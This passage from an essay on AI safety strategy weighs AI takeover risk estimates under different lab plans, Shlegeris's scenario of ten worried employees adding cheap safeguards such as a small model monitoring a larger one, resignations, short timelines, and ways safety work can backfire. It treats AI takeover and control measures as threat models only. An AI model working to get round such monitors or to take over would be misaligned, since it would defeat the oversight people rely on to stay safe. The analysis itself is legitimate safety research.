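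Dean and Larsen defend their proposed cap on capability research in roughly those terms, and they expect it to delay an intelligence explosion by a year. As a rough check, Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months if a lab cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to the proposed 15% at the start of an 18-month takeoff. The two figures are close, given how much each depends on guesswork.

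They differ more on what a year would achieve. Dean and Larsen think it would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, which suggests they would still put the risk above 50%. Gan's model, which draws on an example from the same organisation, puts the risk after a 12-month pause at 40%. The cases aren't identical, because a pause at the start differs from slower research throughout. But if a pause lowered the risk only from 75% to 55%, it would cut the cumulative hazard by 42%, not 63%, and extra safety research in Gan's model would also achieve less than he calculates.

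Partial success with a more ambitious plan could help too. Greenblatt argues that even a worse version of the verified slowdown would work reasonably well, because verification and very strong transparency would help a lot without the rest of the plan. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* similarly argues that alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security can each improve the odds without the others. That is plausible for a thief or a moderately capable AI system, which any one barrier might stop, but less plausible for a superintelligence that needs to find only one way through.

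### Ten worried people

The gradual view also applies to labs that mostly don't care about safety. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company in a hurry that puts little effort into preventing an AI takeover but employs ten people who are really worried about one. They have little budget or influence. Any measure they propose has to be cheap, use little compute and hardly inconvenience their colleagues, or the company will reverse it.

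Within those limits, the ten can collect evidence that the company's models are dangerous, put basic safeguards in place and do alignment research. For example, they could have a small model monitor a larger one. Charbel Raphael guessed that this would add about 10% to the cost of everyday use, but he had not tested it. The ten might get that extra cost approved even if they could never get a six-month delay.

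*Ten people on the inside* contrasts this company with one in a "safety case" regime, whose precautions would make the overall risk minimal if every developer adopted them. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep developers from holding themselves to that standard. The ten people are therefore valuable because the company falls short of the standard, though their work doesn't enable the company to meet it.

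If ten such people were the difference between Plan E and Plan D in Greenblatt's table, they would cut the takeover risk at their company's level of effort from 75% to 45%. That is a huge effect for ten salaries, but 45% is still a terrible level of risk. Shlegeris admits in *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it* that he had lost sight of how bad even a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is. His own estimate had once been much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with more pessimistic people, so 10–20% had come to feel low.

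In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the view that any company worried about alignment must stop on its own and that worried employees should quit, whatever their job. He thinks the best outcome is a long global pause. But if nobody can get one in time, he wants the labs that take alignment seriously to be well ahead, to have good alignment teams, and to use their lead to work on safety before a careless competitor catches up. That would be much harder if all their worried employees resigned.

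Greenblatt's numbers can help to weigh this tradeoff. Suppose a wave of resignations draws public attention, which makes Plan A 1 point more likely and Plan D 1 point less likely. That lowers the risk by about 0.4 points. But if the labs that lost those people also become less willing to use their lead for safety, and 5 points move from Plan C to Plan D, the risk rises by 1.25 points and the resignations do harm overall. If only 1 point moves from Plan C to Plan D, they help slightly. Nobody knows the size of either shift, so this calculation can't show what a particular employee should do. A famous researcher whose resignation would make headlines has a better case for leaving than someone whose departure only the team would notice.

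Concern may also have little time left to take effect. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could come by early 2028 without a slowdown. If the leading company doesn't solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, he argues, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6–12 months. He thinks the three most promising approaches for people without technical skills are pressuring the labs, lobbying California and, if there is a much worse incident than Hugging Face, lobbying the federal government. If he is right, concern that takes five years to change a lab's culture would come too late.

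### How concern can backfire

People worried about AI safety sometimes start new AI companies. A group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety, and Ilya Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence. The hope is that a careful company at the frontier can do better safety research and set an example. But *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* notes that people who worry about existential risk often assume such companies do more harm than good, since each one adds a competitor to the race.

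The effect depends on how other companies respond. In Alexander's fallback plan, careful labs can spend only as much time on safety as their lead over the nearest careless lab allows. If they are six months ahead, a new careful lab joining them doesn't change that lead. But if the newcomer's success attracts investors to the whole field, and the careless lab speeds up by two months as a result, the lead shrinks to four months. The newcomer would then help only if the careful labs got more safety work done in four months with it than they would have in six without it.

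Safety research can also make AI more capable, as training on human feedback did. Gan's tests suggest that whether it does so is one of the most important things to know about safety research. Ten versions of his model assume that safety work doesn't advance capability. If a regulator sets a fixed allocation without knowing which of these ten is true, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's main case is within 0.15 points of the risk under the best fixed choice. If safety work might advance capability, not knowing which version is true can add 5.9 points to the risk. This happens because safety work that advances capability changes the cost of the allocation, and a regulator who knew this could have afforded more safety research.

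A worried lab that slows down could increase the risk if its safety research teaches it too little. Gan assumes that half of the danger at full speed comes from each step up in capability, and that the other half builds up for as long as people run a dangerous model. Moving compute from capability research to safety research means spending longer at each level. In Gan's main case, what people learn in the extra time outweighs the longer exposure, but it would not if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive.

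Visible safety work may also reassure people more than it should. Soares objected to the petition's references to security and oversight partly because readers could "come away feeling like the problem is tractable". A politician who believes capable people are dealing with the danger has less reason to pass a law, even if those people privately think they are failing.

Reassurance can also lead the lab to take more risk. Suppose new safeguards halve the chance that any one of its agents does serious damage, and the lab feels safe enough to run three times as many agents. The expected damage rises by half, even though the safeguards work as promised. Outside reviews could have a similar effect. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, mainly because those models were not capable enough to do much harm. A board that remembered only the word "low" might approve a more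 capable model based on a judgment that no longer applied to it.
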